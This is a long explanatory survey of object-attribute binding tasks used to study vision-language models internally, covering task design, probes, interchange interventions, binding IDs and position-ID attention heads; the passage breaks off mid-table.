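# Object-attribute binding tasks for studying how vision-language models work inside

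## What a binding task tests and how it is built

Researchers use object-attribute binding tasks to study how vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and produce text, represent a scene internally. Each task shows the model several objects and asks a question whose answer depends on which colour, shape or position belongs to which object. For example, one image might contain a red square beside a blue circle, and another a blue square beside a red circle. Both images contain the same colours and shapes, so a list of those features is not enough to tell which image it describes or what colour the circle is.

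*Binding* means representing which features belong to the same object, as opposed to which features are present in the scene. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, express the difference with two strings of zeros and ones. The feature code F has one entry for every feature, and the object code O has one for every possible object. For both images above, F is (1, 1, 1, 1), since red, blue, square and circle all occur. If the possible objects are listed as red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, O is (1, 0, 0, 1) for the first image and (0, 1, 1, 0) for the second. F can be worked out from O, but not the reverse. The uncertainty about O that remains once F is known, written H(O | F) in information theory, measures how much there is to bind. It is one bit for the two images if they are equally common. Three objects with three different colours and three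 different shapes allow six pairings, or about 2.6 bits. In one set of test images that Huang and colleagues generated, each with 18 coloured shapes, specifying the objects takes 39.9 bits, and the list of features supplies only 7.0. Location counts as a feature in this scheme, so two identical red squares in different places are still two objects.

The problem comes from the psychology of human vision. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that people register simple features such as colour and orientation early and in parallel across the visual field, but need focused attention, directed to one location after another, to join them into objects. Without focused attention, people can combine features wrongly, producing what Treisman and Gelade called illusory conjunctions. In their first experiment, the time people took to find a green T among brown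 Ts and green Xs grew in proportion to the number of letters, at about 60 milliseconds per letter scanned. A target with a unique colour or shape took hardly longer to find in a crowded display than in a sparse one.

Some ways of coding a scene avoid this difficulty. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) contrasts codes that reuse the same features across objects with a code that has a separate symbol for every combination, such as one for "red square" and another for "green square". Separate symbols cannot get mixed up, so there is nothing to bind, but this code needs many more of them. Eight colours and eight shapes require 64 symbols instead of 16, and a ninth colour adds eight more. The paper takes the binding errors of VLMs as a sign that these models do reuse features. Huang and colleagues recount such an error from earlier work, in which a model had to describe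 one cell of a grid of patterns and reported "a triangle with an X inside", mixing that cell with its neighbour. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that fine-tuning a model to point at objects by their coordinates eliminated binding errors on the new tasks they tried, which fits Treisman and Gelade's account of attention moving from object to object.

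### The parts of a vision-language model

The VLMs in these experiments consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model, in that order. The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each. Its layers pass information between patches, so the vector for a patch of empty background can carry information about the objects around it. The projector, a much smaller network, converts the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can take as input. Each of these vectors is an *image token*, which represents one patch of the image inside the language model. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses images that become 12 × 12 image tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model used throughout this research. Each token covers 28 × 28 pixels, and each object covers four tokens.

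The language model handles image tokens much as it handles the tokens of the text, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to that vector:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the vector entering layer l, aₗ is what the layer's attention heads add, and mₗ is what a feedforward network adds, working on each position separately. Information that an early layer writes into the stream therefore stays available to later layers unless something overwrites it.

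Attention heads are the only parts of the language model that move information from one position to another. Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query at the position that receives information, and a key and a value at each position that may supply it. The head compares the query q with every key kⱼ and turns the results into weights that add up to one,

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ / √d),

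where d is the length of the vectors. Its output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ. The match between query and key thus settles where information comes from, and the value settles what arrives. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) gives a concrete case, from a task with four panels that each hold a shape and a letter. In heads that the paper calls binding heads, the queries carried which shape the text requested, and the keys of the image tokens carried the layout of the panels. When the researchers replaced those keys with the keys from a different layout, the model's behaviour followed the new layout in about 83% of cases. The letter itself travelled in the values of another group of heads.

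The model produces its answer at the last token of the prompt, where it predicts the next word from the residual stream. A text token can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The image normally comes before the question, so the image tokens have the same content whatever the question is. The model therefore has to match the question to the scene at the text tokens, and the information the answer depends on has to reach the last one.

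Patches make binding easier, because a red square's colour and shape occupy the same place in the image and so enter the same tokens. But an object usually spans several patches, and any one of them may not show its shape. The model still has to use the word "circle" to find the circle's tokens, then fetch the colour from those tokens rather than from the square's. If it instead pooled the colours of all image tokens at the last position, it would have a list of colours there without the information about which one belongs to the circle.

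### Which questions require binding

Suppose a model represented every colour and shape in an image but not which colour went with which shape. If it were asked for the colour of the circle in an image of N objects, each a different colour, it would be right 1/N of the time, or half the time with two objects. A model's accuracy is evidence of binding only if it exceeds this baseline, which is higher than the score for ignoring the image and guessing among all the colours in the dataset. Repeated colours raise the baseline further. If a scene has two red objects and one blue, and the question is equally likely to be about any of them, a model that always gives the most common colour in the scene will be right two times in three.

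The wording of the question can also give away part of the answer. Cui and colleagues place three squares in a row or column and ask the model to complete a sentence such as "The color of the square to the left of the green square is", where green is the colour of the middle square. They put chance at 33.3%. But the middle colour cannot be the answer, so a model with only a list of the colours could rule it out and guess between the other two, scoring 50%. Pixtral-12B, the weakest of their five models, completes 55% of these sentences correctly, which is well above 33.3% but only a little above 50%.

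Caption completion, in which the text describes all the objects except one, is more vulnerable to elimination. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image with a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle and the caption "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". A model can get "green triangle" without binding by crossing red, blue, square and circle off the list of features, although Assouel, Campbell and colleagues hold that success requires accurate binding. When objects share features, a model can count instead. If an image contains two red and two blue objects and the caption has mentioned both red ones and one blue one, the missing object must be blue, and its shape can be found the same way. A stricter version would leave two objects out of the caption. If only the red square were described, "blue triangle"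 would be a possible error, and a model that didn't know which color went with which shape would make such an error half the time.

Because the task can be solved by elimination, high accuracy on caption completion is weak evidence of binding on its own, and showing that a VLM binds requires evidence from inside the model. VLMs don't necessarily use this shortcut, though. They make more errors when objects share features, which we would not expect from a model that counted reliably.

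A model can also answer without binding if each shape always has the same colour. In one of Cui and colleagues' image sets, the squares are always red, the circles green and the triangles blue. If the question were "What colour is the triangle?", a model that had learned these pairings could answer without using the image. Cui and colleagues avoid this by asking for the neighbour of the middle shape, which varies from image to image. A model can learn an experimenter's pairings only if it is trained on the task, but it can learn from general training that everyday objects have usual colours, such as that bananas are mostly yellow. Treisman and Gelade made the same point about people, who are unlikely to see a blue sun in a yellow sky even when their attention is elsewhere. Researchers can prevent this shortcut by pairing every colour with every shape equally often.

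Finally, the question must pick out one object. "What colour is the star?" has no single answer in a scene with two stars, so the question needs a second feature or a position. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* includes a variant that requests "the red star" when the other panels contain a red circle and a blue star, so each word alone fits two panels and only the combination fits one. A question can also identify the object by position, as in "What is the colour of the object on the left?", which tests whether the model binds colour to position and does not involve shape.

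### Designing the scenes

Adding objects lowers the score a model can reach without pairing attributes with objects, and it makes errors more likely. But most interventions on a model's internals start from questions the model answers correctly, because a change from one wrong answer to another is hard to interpret. Cui and colleagues therefore use three objects and keep only pairs of inputs where the model answers both correctly. Even then, they could use only 50 pairs for Pixtral-12B, compared with 100 for the other models. Assouel and colleagues use two objects to locate the relevant attention heads and larger grids to study errors.

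Fixed spacing in a grid or row makes it easy to tell which image tokens belong to which object. In What'sUp, a set of photographs, objects vary in size and position, so Cui and colleagues had to draw a box around each object and work out which tokens fell inside it. But a fixed layout also ties an object's order to its absolute position, so the third square in a row is always at the right-hand edge. To separate order from position, Cui and colleagues drew the same row of three squares in two places, shifted so that the last square of one row was exactly where the first square of the other was. Placing objects freely also weakens the link between order and position, and Huang and colleagues scattered their objects at random without overlap.

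Object size matters relative to patch size. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, describes shapes of 56 × 56 pixels on patches of 28 × 28, so that every shape fills a block of 2 × 2 patches and no patch contains parts of two objects. This also makes the task harder than it would be with tiny shapes, because if an object fitted into a single patch, one vector would encode both its colour and its shape.

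The same researchers vary how many features the objects share, from *low-entropy* scenes, where objects share many colours and shapes, to *high-entropy* scenes, where their colours and shapes are distinct.

| Grid | Image size in pixels | Low-entropy objects | High-entropy objects | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 280 × 280 | all 4 combinations of 2 colours and 2 shapes | the 4 most distinct combinations of 4 colours and 4 shapes | 1,600 |
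| 3 × 3 | 392 × 392 | all 9 combinations of 3 colours and 3 shapes | 9 objects, each with its own colour and shape | 4,050 |
| 4 × 4 | 504 × 504 | all 16 combinations of 4 colours and 4 shapes | 16 combinations of 9 colours and 9 shapes | 5,120 |

The label "high-entropy" is relative in the largest grid, because its 16 objects share nine colours and some must repeat. The trial numbers come from a balanced design in which every object is the target at every position equally often. In the smallest grid, for instance, each of the 4 × 4 combinations of object and position occurs 100 times. Favouring one object or corner therefore doesn't improve a model's score.

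The form of the question determines which internal steps a researcher can observe. To name the colour of a given shape, the model must find the shape in the image and then identify its colour. Caption completion adds a step, because the model must also work out which object the text has yet to mention. For a question about a neighbour, it must get from one object to the next. In other tasks the model states the relation itself, as in "Is the dog to the left or to the right of the newspaper?", or matches objects to descriptions. *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding* (Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi, 2025) uses a matching task with three-dimensional objects and text. Where possible the answer is a single token, so that researchers can measure the effect of an intervention as a change in that token's probability. Cui and colleagues instruct the model to respond with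 a single token.

Cui and colleagues ask each two-choice question twice, with the options in either order, and count it as correct only if the model is right both times. Independent guessing then scores 25%, and a model that always picks the first option scores 0%. But a model that always answers "left" would still beat the guessing baseline. The questions come in mirrored pairs (the dog relative to the newspaper, then the newspaper relative to the dog), so "left" would be correct for half of them in both orders, and the model would score 50%.

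### Probes and interchange interventions

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations, the vectors the model computes as it processes an input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes Wh + b from an activation h, using learned weights W and a learned offset b, and predicts the class with the highest score. Cui and colleagues trained such probes on image tokens from 90 images to tell whether a token came from the first, second or third object. On 30 other images, the probes were almost always right.

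That result shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A probe is separate from the model and has its own weights, so it can pick up a regularity that no later layer depends on. In a fixed layout, it can also succeed by using position alone, because vision encoders give each patch information about its place in the image, which is enough to tell the left-hand object from the right-hand one. Huang and colleagues state the limitation for their own measurements. From the full set of patch vectors of DINOv2-Large, a vision encoder, their probe recovered 92.2% of the information about which objects were present, compared with 48.5% from the single vector in which the encoder summarises the image. VLMs receive the full set, so on this evidence missing information is unlikely to fully explain their binding errors. Determining whether a language model uses what the probe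 found requires an experiment that changes the activations.

The standard experiment is the *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching. It uses a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that in the simplest case differ in one chosen factor. The researcher runs the model on both, copies an activation from the second run into the first, and lets the remaining layers finish. If x is the original input, x′ the counterfactual one and f the model, the new output is

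f(x; hₗ ← hₗ(x′)),

meaning the output for x with the activation at layer l replaced by its counterpart from x′. Everything else about the first run stays as it was, so any change in the answer must come from the replaced activation.

In an example from Cui and colleagues, the original image has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right. The question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the middle one, which is red. The counterfactual image has squares of other colours, and its question asks for the square on the right, which is black. The researchers copy the residual stream at the last token from the second run into the first. If the model still answers "red", the vector copied at that layer held nothing that decides the answer. If it answers "blue", the vector held the instruction to take the right-hand square, and the model applied it to the original image. If it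 answers "black", the vector already contained the colour. The pair has to differ in both colours and direction. If both images had the same colours, the second and third outcomes would both be "blue", and the experiment could not separate a representation of place from a representation of colour.

Other questions need a pair that differs in only one way. To find heads that handle position, Assouel and colleagues keep the caption and both objects the same but swap the objects' places, so the copied activation can change only position. They then score each head by how far the copy moves the model from the original answer a towards the answer a* that their hypothesis predicts. The score is the logit of a* minus the logit of a after the intervention, minus the same difference before it. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities. If a* starts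 4 points behind a and ends 3 points ahead, the head scores 7. Cui and colleagues instead report the average probability of the predicted answer.

Probes and interventions can give conflicting results for the same tokens. Cui and colleagues used probes to decode an object's position from its tokens almost without error, but when they swapped the tokens of the left and right squares between runs, the model's answers did not reliably change. The background around the squares also contained the position information, and swapping it along with the squares did change the answers. A replacement that has no effect may therefore mean that the model does not use an activation, or that it has the same information from elsewhere. Even a replacement that changes the answers leaves some doubt, because the patched run combines activations that might never occur together in an ordinary run.

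All of these methods depend on the program that generates the scenes. It records the colour, shape and place of every object, and these records supply the correct answers, the labels for training probes, and the predicted answer for every intervention. The program can also redraw an image with one thing changed, which Cui and colleagues note is not currently possible with unmodified photographs. But it doesn't record how the model arrives at an answer. One model may find the third position and read off the colour there, while another rules out the colours it can exclude, and both may give the same correct answer to the same image.

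## Matching objects in an image to their descriptions in text

One hypothesis about how VLMs keep an object's features together comes from research on text-only language models. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave such models short passages that pair people with countries. For example, after reading that "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", the model has to answer which city Bob lives in. It can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but it can learn only from the passage that this Bob lives there, so it has to represent the pairing in its activations.

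### Binding IDs in text

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model gives each pair an index k, which is 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand. The activation at each name or country is then the sum of a content vector f, which depends on the word, and a binding vector b, which depends only on the index:

Z(Bob) = fₑ(Bob) + bₑ(1)

Z(Thailand) = fₐ(Thailand) + bₐ(1)

Z is the residual stream at that word across all layers, and the subscripts e and a stand for entity (the person) and attribute (the country). The vectors bₑ(1) and bₐ(1) need not be equal, but they share an index, which links Bob to Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt call this pair of vectors a binding ID. To answer the question about Bob, the model finds the country whose binding vector has the same index as Bob's.

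If the formula is right, an activation from one passage should be able to replace the corresponding activation in another. Suppose a second passage begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. Copying the activation of "Italy" over that of "France" replaces fₐ(France) + bₐ(0) with fₐ(Italy) + bₐ(0). The index stays the same, so the model should now answer "Rome" for Alice and still answer "Bangkok" for Bob. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. They tested it on LLaMA-30b, a language model from Meta, and its answers matched the prediction whether they replaced the activations of names, countries or both. During these interchange interventions, they kept the passage's other activations fixed, so a replacement could affect the answer only once the model processed the question.

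The hypothesis also predicts that the model finds the country by its index and not by where it stands in the passage. Testing this requires moving an activation without changing it, which is possible because of how these models encode position. They use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The match between a query at position m and a key at position n is

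(Rₘ W_q xₘ)ᵀ (Rₙ W_k xₙ),

where x is the activation, W_q and W_k are learned matrices that turn activations into queries and keys, and R is the rotation. Position enters only at this step, and RoPE adds nothing to the residual stream. Replacing Rₙ with the rotation for another position makes the same activation appear to come from there. Feng and Steinhardt moved the two names past each other in this way until they had traded places, and the answers hardly changed. When they moved the countries, whichever one appeared later became somewhat more likely, no matter whom the question was about. They treat this as a general bias towards nearby tokens, and correct for it by comparing each answer's log probability with its median across questions.

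The most direct test edits the binding vectors themselves. Researchers cannot observe b separately, but they can estimate how it differs between two indices. Feng and Steinhardt took the activations of second-mentioned countries, subtracted those of first-mentioned countries from other passages, and averaged over 500 samples:

Δₐ = mean[Z(second country) − Z(first country)] ≈ bₐ(1) − bₐ(0)

The countries vary from sample to sample, so their content vectors roughly cancel, leaving the difference in binding vectors, called the *mean-difference vector*. Adding Δₐ to the first country in a new passage and subtracting it from the second should swap their indices, so that the model gives Alice's city for Bob and Bob's for Alice.

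Before the edit, LLaMA-30b answered correctly 99% of the time for the first person and 100% for the second. Swapping the countries' binding vectors reduced these accuracies to 0% and 3%, and swapping the names' vectors reduced them to 0% and 1%. If the edit had only damaged the representations, the model would still have picked the right one of the two cities about half the time, so accuracy near zero means it consistently named the other person's city. Swapping both sets of vectors made the indices match again and restored accuracy to 97% and 99%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

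### How general the text result is

Feng and Steinhardt repeated the mean-difference edits with three pairs, shifting every index by one place, and found the expected effect on most tasks in the LLaMA and Pythia families. The edits worked better in larger models. They also tested whether binding vectors from one task would work in another. Starting with three people and three countries, they subtracted the differences between indices, which left every pair with the same index and reduced accuracy to about the 33% expected by chance. They then added differences estimated on other tasks:

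| Task that supplied the vectors | Accuracy on people and capitals |
|---|---|
| People and capitals | 0.88 |
| The same facts, with all the people listed before all the countries | 0.87 |
| People and the foods they like | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes described in text | 0.71 |
| People and short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

In the original passages, each person shares a sentence with one country, so the index could have been a label for the sentence. The second row tests this with passages that list all the people and then all the countries in one sentence, and the vectors still transfer. The biographies are a harder case because each attribute is about a sentence long and no single token represents it.

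But the index still follows the order of mention in these tasks. The first person goes with the first country even when the passage lists all the people first. The binding vector for index 0 might therefore represent "mentioned first", which is independent of the words but still information about order. The rotary test doesn't exclude this, because it changes an activation's apparent position but not its contents.

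Feng and Steinhardt also found a task that a model does without binding IDs. A prompt listed two lettered options, "Positive" and "Negative", before a film review, and the model had to answer with the right letter. They used Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, because LLaMA-30b could not do the task. They prepared two prompts with the options in the same order but the letters exchanged. Under the binding ID hypothesis, the activations at the option words should be interchangeable between the prompts, because each word and its index are the same in both. Yet copying only the activations at the end of each option word and the following space from one prompt to the other almost always changed the answer. These activations must have contained the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. So a model's success on a binding task is not by itself evidence that it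 uses binding IDs.

### The Shapes task

Saravanan and colleagues adapted these experiments to VLMs in their Shapes task. They used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to render images of two objects. Each object is a cone, cube, cylinder or sphere, and is red, blue, green, yellow, cyan or purple. The two always differ in both shape and colour, so there are 360 possible combinations for each pair of positions in the image. A text then assigns a lettered item to each object by its colour, as in "The green object contains item P. The red object contains item I." The question is about one of the objects, identified by its shape, as in "Which item does the sphere contain?"

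The model needs both the image and the text to answer. The image shows a green sphere but no letters, and the text links green to P but doesn't mention a sphere. The letters are assigned at random, so general knowledge doesn't help. Without binding, the model would choose the right letter half the time.

The hypothesis is the same sum as before, with image tokens in the place of names:

Z(object k) = fₒ(object k) + bₒ(k)

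The colour word and the letter that go with object k each have their own content vector and binding vector for k. Suppose the sphere is object 0. When the model processes the text, "green" and then "P" acquire binding vectors for index 0. When it processes the question, it finds the image tokens that represent a sphere, identifies their index as 0, and retrieves the letter with that index.

All the experiments used LLaVA-OneVision-7B, an open VLM that encodes several crops of each image. The images were 384 × 384 pixels. Each object appeared in two crops and covered 5 × 5 image tokens in each, so the researchers had to edit two sets of tokens per object. They stored the activations for the image and the text, edited some of them, and held them all fixed while the model processed the question. By then, the letter's token already contained any information it had received from the image. The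 experiments therefore test how the model uses a binding to answer a question, but not how it forms one.

### Replacing the objects

The first experiment tests factorizability. Saravanan and colleagues ran the model on a scene with a green sphere and a red cube, and on another whose text mentions a yellow and a purple object. They copied the image tokens of a cone from the second scene over those of the sphere and asked the model what the cone contains. No object in the text matches the cone's colour, so comparing colours when answering would give no basis for choosing P. If the model matches indices instead, it should choose P, because the cone's tokens have the binding vector that the sphere's tokens had.

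The model's choices matched the hypothesis's prediction. Saravanan and colleagues report the mean log probability of each letter, where a value closer to zero means a more likely letter. When asked about the original first object, the model gave the correct letter −9.29 and the other letter −13.59. For a shape that was not in the image, the values were nearly equal, at −12.12 and −11.61. After the replacement, the model gave the first object's letter −9.41 and the other letter −13.23 when asked about the new shape, almost the same gap as for the original object. For the replaced shape, the values were now −10.99 and −11.27, nearly equal as they were for a shape not in the image.

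Replacing the second object did not remove its effect as completely, and the model still favoured its old letter, with −10.83 against −12.51. This gap of about 1.7 is much smaller than the original 4.5, but larger than the roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for shapes that had never been in the image. Replacing both objects left a gap of 1.4. Some information about the second object's shape must have remained in activations outside the replaced tokens, either elsewhere in the image or in the text.

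If the logarithms are natural, −9.29 corresponds to a probability of about 0.0001, so even without an intervention, the model placed nearly all its probability on tokens other than the correct letter. Saravanan and colleagues count an answer as correct when the right letter is more likely than the other letter in the text. An accuracy of 1.00 therefore means that the model always ranked the two letters correctly, which is evidence of binding, but it might not have produced the correct letter when generating an answer freely.

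As expected, when Saravanan and colleagues replaced the activations for the letter P with those for a new letter, the model gave the new letter for the sphere. Replacing the colour words' activations changed nothing, which they also expected because the old and new colour words have the same index.

### Editing the binding vectors

The mean-difference vector for objects comes from scenes in which the same object has a different index. If a green sphere is object 0 in one scene and object 1 in another, subtracting its tokens in the first scene from its tokens in the second removes the content, and

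Δₒ = mean[Z(as object 1) − Z(as object 0)] ≈ bₒ(1) − bₒ(0).

Saravanan and colleagues estimated Δₒ, and the corresponding vectors for colour words and letters, from a separate set of scenes. These contained frustums, pyramids, prisms and toroids in lime, pink, gold, brown, orange and azure, with lowercase letters for the items. None of these shapes, colours or lowercase letters appear in the test scenes. The researchers then added Δₒ to the first object's tokens and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same to the letters and colour words with their own vectors. The table shows how often the model still gave each object its original letter.

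| Binding vectors edited | First object | Second object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Letters | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Colour words | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects and letters | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Objects, letters and colour words | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Random vectors of equal length, for any of these edits | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pattern closely matches the one Feng and Steinhardt found in text. Editing the objects or the letters alone makes the model choose the wrong letter almost every time, and editing both restores the original answers. This recovery would be hard to explain if each edit merely disrupted the model, because two disruptions should do more harm than one. The vectors also work on shapes, colours and letters that weren't used to estimate them, which is good evidence that they don't depend on content. The number of test scenes is unstated, but every accuracy is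 a multiple of 0.05, as it would be with only 20 scenes, in which case 0.95 and 1.00 would differ by a single scene.

The results for colour words are much less informative. The hypothesis predicts no change when the researchers replace these words or edit their binding vectors, since the question is about a shape and the answer is a letter. But the same would happen if the colour words had no binding vectors at all, or if the model used those vectors only while processing the text. Saravanan and colleagues conclude that an object's image tokens share a binding ID with the words that refer to it. Their experiments support this for the letters but give no evidence of it for the colour words, which are the only words in the text that describe the objects' appearance.

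A question such as "What colour is the object that contains item P?" would test the colour words, because their activations would then supply the answer. Feng and Steinhardt ran a similar test on text passages that each linked a name, a country and a hobby, such as Carol from Italy, who likes arts, and asked for each of the three in turn. Exchanging the binding vectors of only the term named in the question, or only the term it asked for, reduced accuracy from 100% to between 0% and 3% in every case. Exchanging both restored it to at least 99%.

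### Position in the sequence and place in the image

Saravanan and colleagues also repeated the rotary test. They shifted the image tokens of the two objects towards each other by up to 120 positions, far enough for the objects to swap places in the sequence, and the correct letter remained the more likely one at every shift. The same was true when they shifted the letters and the colour words. They conclude that the model relies only on binding IDs, regardless of where the activations are.

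This conclusion holds for position in the token sequence, but an object in an image, unlike a word in a text, also has a spatial location, such as left or right. The vision encoder represents this location in the image tokens' vectors before the language model receives them. Changing the rotation changes only the position that the language model's attention uses, so if the sphere's tokens contained the information "on the left", they would still contain it after the shift. The rotary test therefore cannot distinguish an abstract index from a representation of where the object is in the image.

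The other tests don't distinguish them either, because the objects in the Shapes task always occupy the same two places. Suppose the binding vector represented the object's place, and the token for P contained the place of the object that P belongs to. A cone copied from one scene to the same place in another would then get the sphere's letter. Adding the mean-difference vector would change the represented place of each object and so swap their letters. Editing the objects and letters together would cancel out. Random vectors would have no effect, because they don't point in the direction that represents place. All of these predictions match the results.

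The example Saravanan and colleagues use to illustrate their estimate of Δₒ makes this explanation more likely. A green sphere is object 0 in one scene and object 1 in the other, even though the same text accompanies both and mentions the green object first. The index therefore appears to follow the object's place in the image rather than the order of mention. If they built all the scenes this way, Δₒ is the average difference between an object's tokens in one place and the same object's tokens in the other, which is exactly what someone would compute to find a vector that represents place.

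In the example, the words up to and including "item P" are the same in both scenes, so only the image can cause a difference in the activation of P. If the researchers estimated the vector for letters from such pairs, it contains information from the image, such as the place of the green object. That would be real binding between image and text through place, which would fit the argument by Assouel and colleagues that VLMs bind visual features through position IDs.

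A representation of an object's location would satisfy Feng and Steinhardt's definition of a binding ID, which requires only that b depend on the index and not on the content. But Saravanan and colleagues describe the binding vectors as abstract, and an abstract index should work wherever the objects are. Researchers could test this by estimating Δₒ from objects side by side and applying it to objects one above the other. The vector should still swap the letters if it represents "second object", but not if it represents "right instead of left". They could also mention the right-hand object first in half the texts and report those results separately, to see whether order of mention contributes. Saravanan's 2025 master's thesis, *Towards understanding Compositionality in Vision-Language Models*, presents the same experiments with the same model and includes neither test.

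Two objects are also too few to show how the model distinguishes among several. With two objects and two letters, only one letter is wrong, so an edit that made the model reject the correct letter would look like an exchange of indices. With three, the hypothesis predicts which of the two wrong letters the model should choose, as it did in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments with three pairs. A list of two also has no middle, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that text-only language models cannot rely on position to retrieve the right item from the middle of a list. The effects of binding ID edits in text depended on model size, so results from a single VLM with seven billion parameters may not carry over to smaller or larger ones.

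### Editing the area around each object

The experiments on image tokens worked best when Saravanan and colleagues edited three extra tokens on every side of each object, in both crops. This enlarges the edited area from 5 × 5 tokens to 11 × 11, so only 25 of its 121 tokens cover the object. They give no results for a narrower area, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from the object's own tokens.

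There are at least two possible reasons why the wider area helps. Tokens just outside an object may contain some of its shape and colour, and they may also represent its place, as Cui and colleagues found for background tokens. The mean-difference vector is more likely to reflect place in these outer tokens, because they show background whether the object is at one location or the other. Editing the object and the surrounding ring separately would show which tokens the model depends on. If editing the ring alone swapped the letters, it would be hard to argue that the binding vector belongs to the object's tokens.

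## Describing the object that a caption leaves out

The Shapes task tests whether a model links an object to the words that refer to it, but it doesn't show which parts of the model make the link. Assouel and colleagues looked for those parts with a caption-completion task, which they call a *scene description task*, where the model has to name the one coloured shape that the caption leaves out. They concluded that VLMs keep track of objects through *position IDs*, which are binding IDs that mark each object by its place in the image, whatever its colour or shape. Three groups of attention heads in the language model retrieve and use these IDs.

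The first version of the study, from June 2025, covers only Qwen2-VL-7B and describes two groups of heads, with evidence for a third in its appendix. The version published at ICLR 2026 describes all three groups and covers seven models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7 and 32 billion parameters), LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion) and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Some of the same researchers had found a comparable sequence in text-only models. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes three successive computations that convert words into abstract variables, work on the variables, and convert the result back into words.

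### Three groups of attention heads

For example, a model might be given an image with an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right, and the caption "In this image there is an orange triangle and a". The model should continue with "purple". Here, the left-hand position is 0 and the right-hand position is 1.

The *ID retrieval heads* act at the words "orange triangle". Their queries carry this description, which matches the keys of the image tokens on the left. The heads then copy those tokens' place, 0, into the residual stream at the same words.

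The *ID selection heads* work at the last token, "a". They detect that the caption has already mentioned the object in place 0, and write the place of the missing object, 1, into the residual stream.

The *feature retrieval heads* also work at the last token, in later layers. Their queries encode place 1, which matches the keys of the image tokens on the right, and the values of those tokens supply "purple".

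The first group, ID retrieval heads, uses features to look up a place, and the last group, feature retrieval heads, does the reverse. The middle step works only with places, so colours and shapes never have to pass through it.

In Qwen2-VL, which has 28 layers, the ID retrieval heads are mainly in layers 12 to 16, the ID selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27. The first version put the same three groups in layers 15 to 17, 18 to 21 and 21 to 27, so the order is more certain than the exact boundaries.

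In the first version, Assouel and colleagues measured where each group of heads attends by averaging the attention weights of its highest-scoring heads, using images of four objects. The ID retrieval heads attended from the words describing an object to that object's image tokens. The feature retrieval heads attended from the last token to the image tokens of the object that the model was about to describe. The ID selection heads attended little to the image and mostly to the words for the object just described and the comma after them, as expected if those words already contain that object's place. But attention weights don't show whether the heads transfer an object's place, its colour or both.

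### Measuring what the activations represent

To find out what the activations contain, Assouel and colleagues used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). If some activations represent only an object's place, they should be similar in any two trials with the object in the same place, even if it is a red square in one and a green star in the other. The researchers made a table of how similar the model's activations were for each pair of trials. They then made a second table of the similarities they would expect if the activations represented only place, and a third for features. The correlation between the model's table and each of the other two measures how well the activations fit that hypothesis.

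The expected similarity for place is

1 − D / D_max,

where D is the distance between the objects in the two trials and D_max is the largest distance in the dataset. In a 2 × 2 grid, this equals 1 for the same place, 0.29 for neighbouring places and 0 for opposite corners. For features, a pair gets half a point for the same colour and half for the same shape.

Assouel and colleagues ran this analysis on the commas after each description in the caption and on the last token. In Qwen2-VL, the activations for the objects already described fitted the place table best in layers 14 to 17. At the last token, the fit with the missing object's place was best in layers 18 to 21, and the fit with its features was best in layers 23 to 26. Projecting the last token's activations onto the two directions in which they varied most showed the same pattern. At layer 19 the activations clustered by place, with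 colours and shapes mixed together, and at layer 27 they clustered by object, with places mixed together.

RSA on a small grid can show that activations depend on place, but it is poor at showing whether the model represents places as coordinates on a map or as unrelated labels. If the model gave each place an arbitrary label, so that two activations were identical for the same place and equally unlike for any two different places, their correlation with the expected table would still be about 0.95 in a 2 × 2 grid and about 0.69 in a 3 × 3 grid.

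*Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, an independent replication on a personal blog, found the peaks in the same order in all the models it covers, although the place signal in LLaVA-1.5-7B was weaker than in the original. It also found a second peak for features at the last token in the first layers, before the model could have retrieved them through a position ID. The caption might explain this peak, because if the set of objects is always the same, naming all but one reveals which is missing. Like a probe, RSA can't show whether the model uses the information that the method detects.

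### Three patching conditions

To find the attention heads that perform each step, Assouel and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from one run of the model into another. Both runs used the same caption. Each run's image showed two objects, and the two images differed in one respect.

| Heads sought | Change in the second image | Where the head's output is replaced | Predicted answer |
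|---|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | The two triangles swap places | At the words "orange triangle" | Orange |
| ID selection | The two triangles swap places | At the last token | Orange |
| Feature retrieval | The purple triangle becomes pink | At the last token | Pink |

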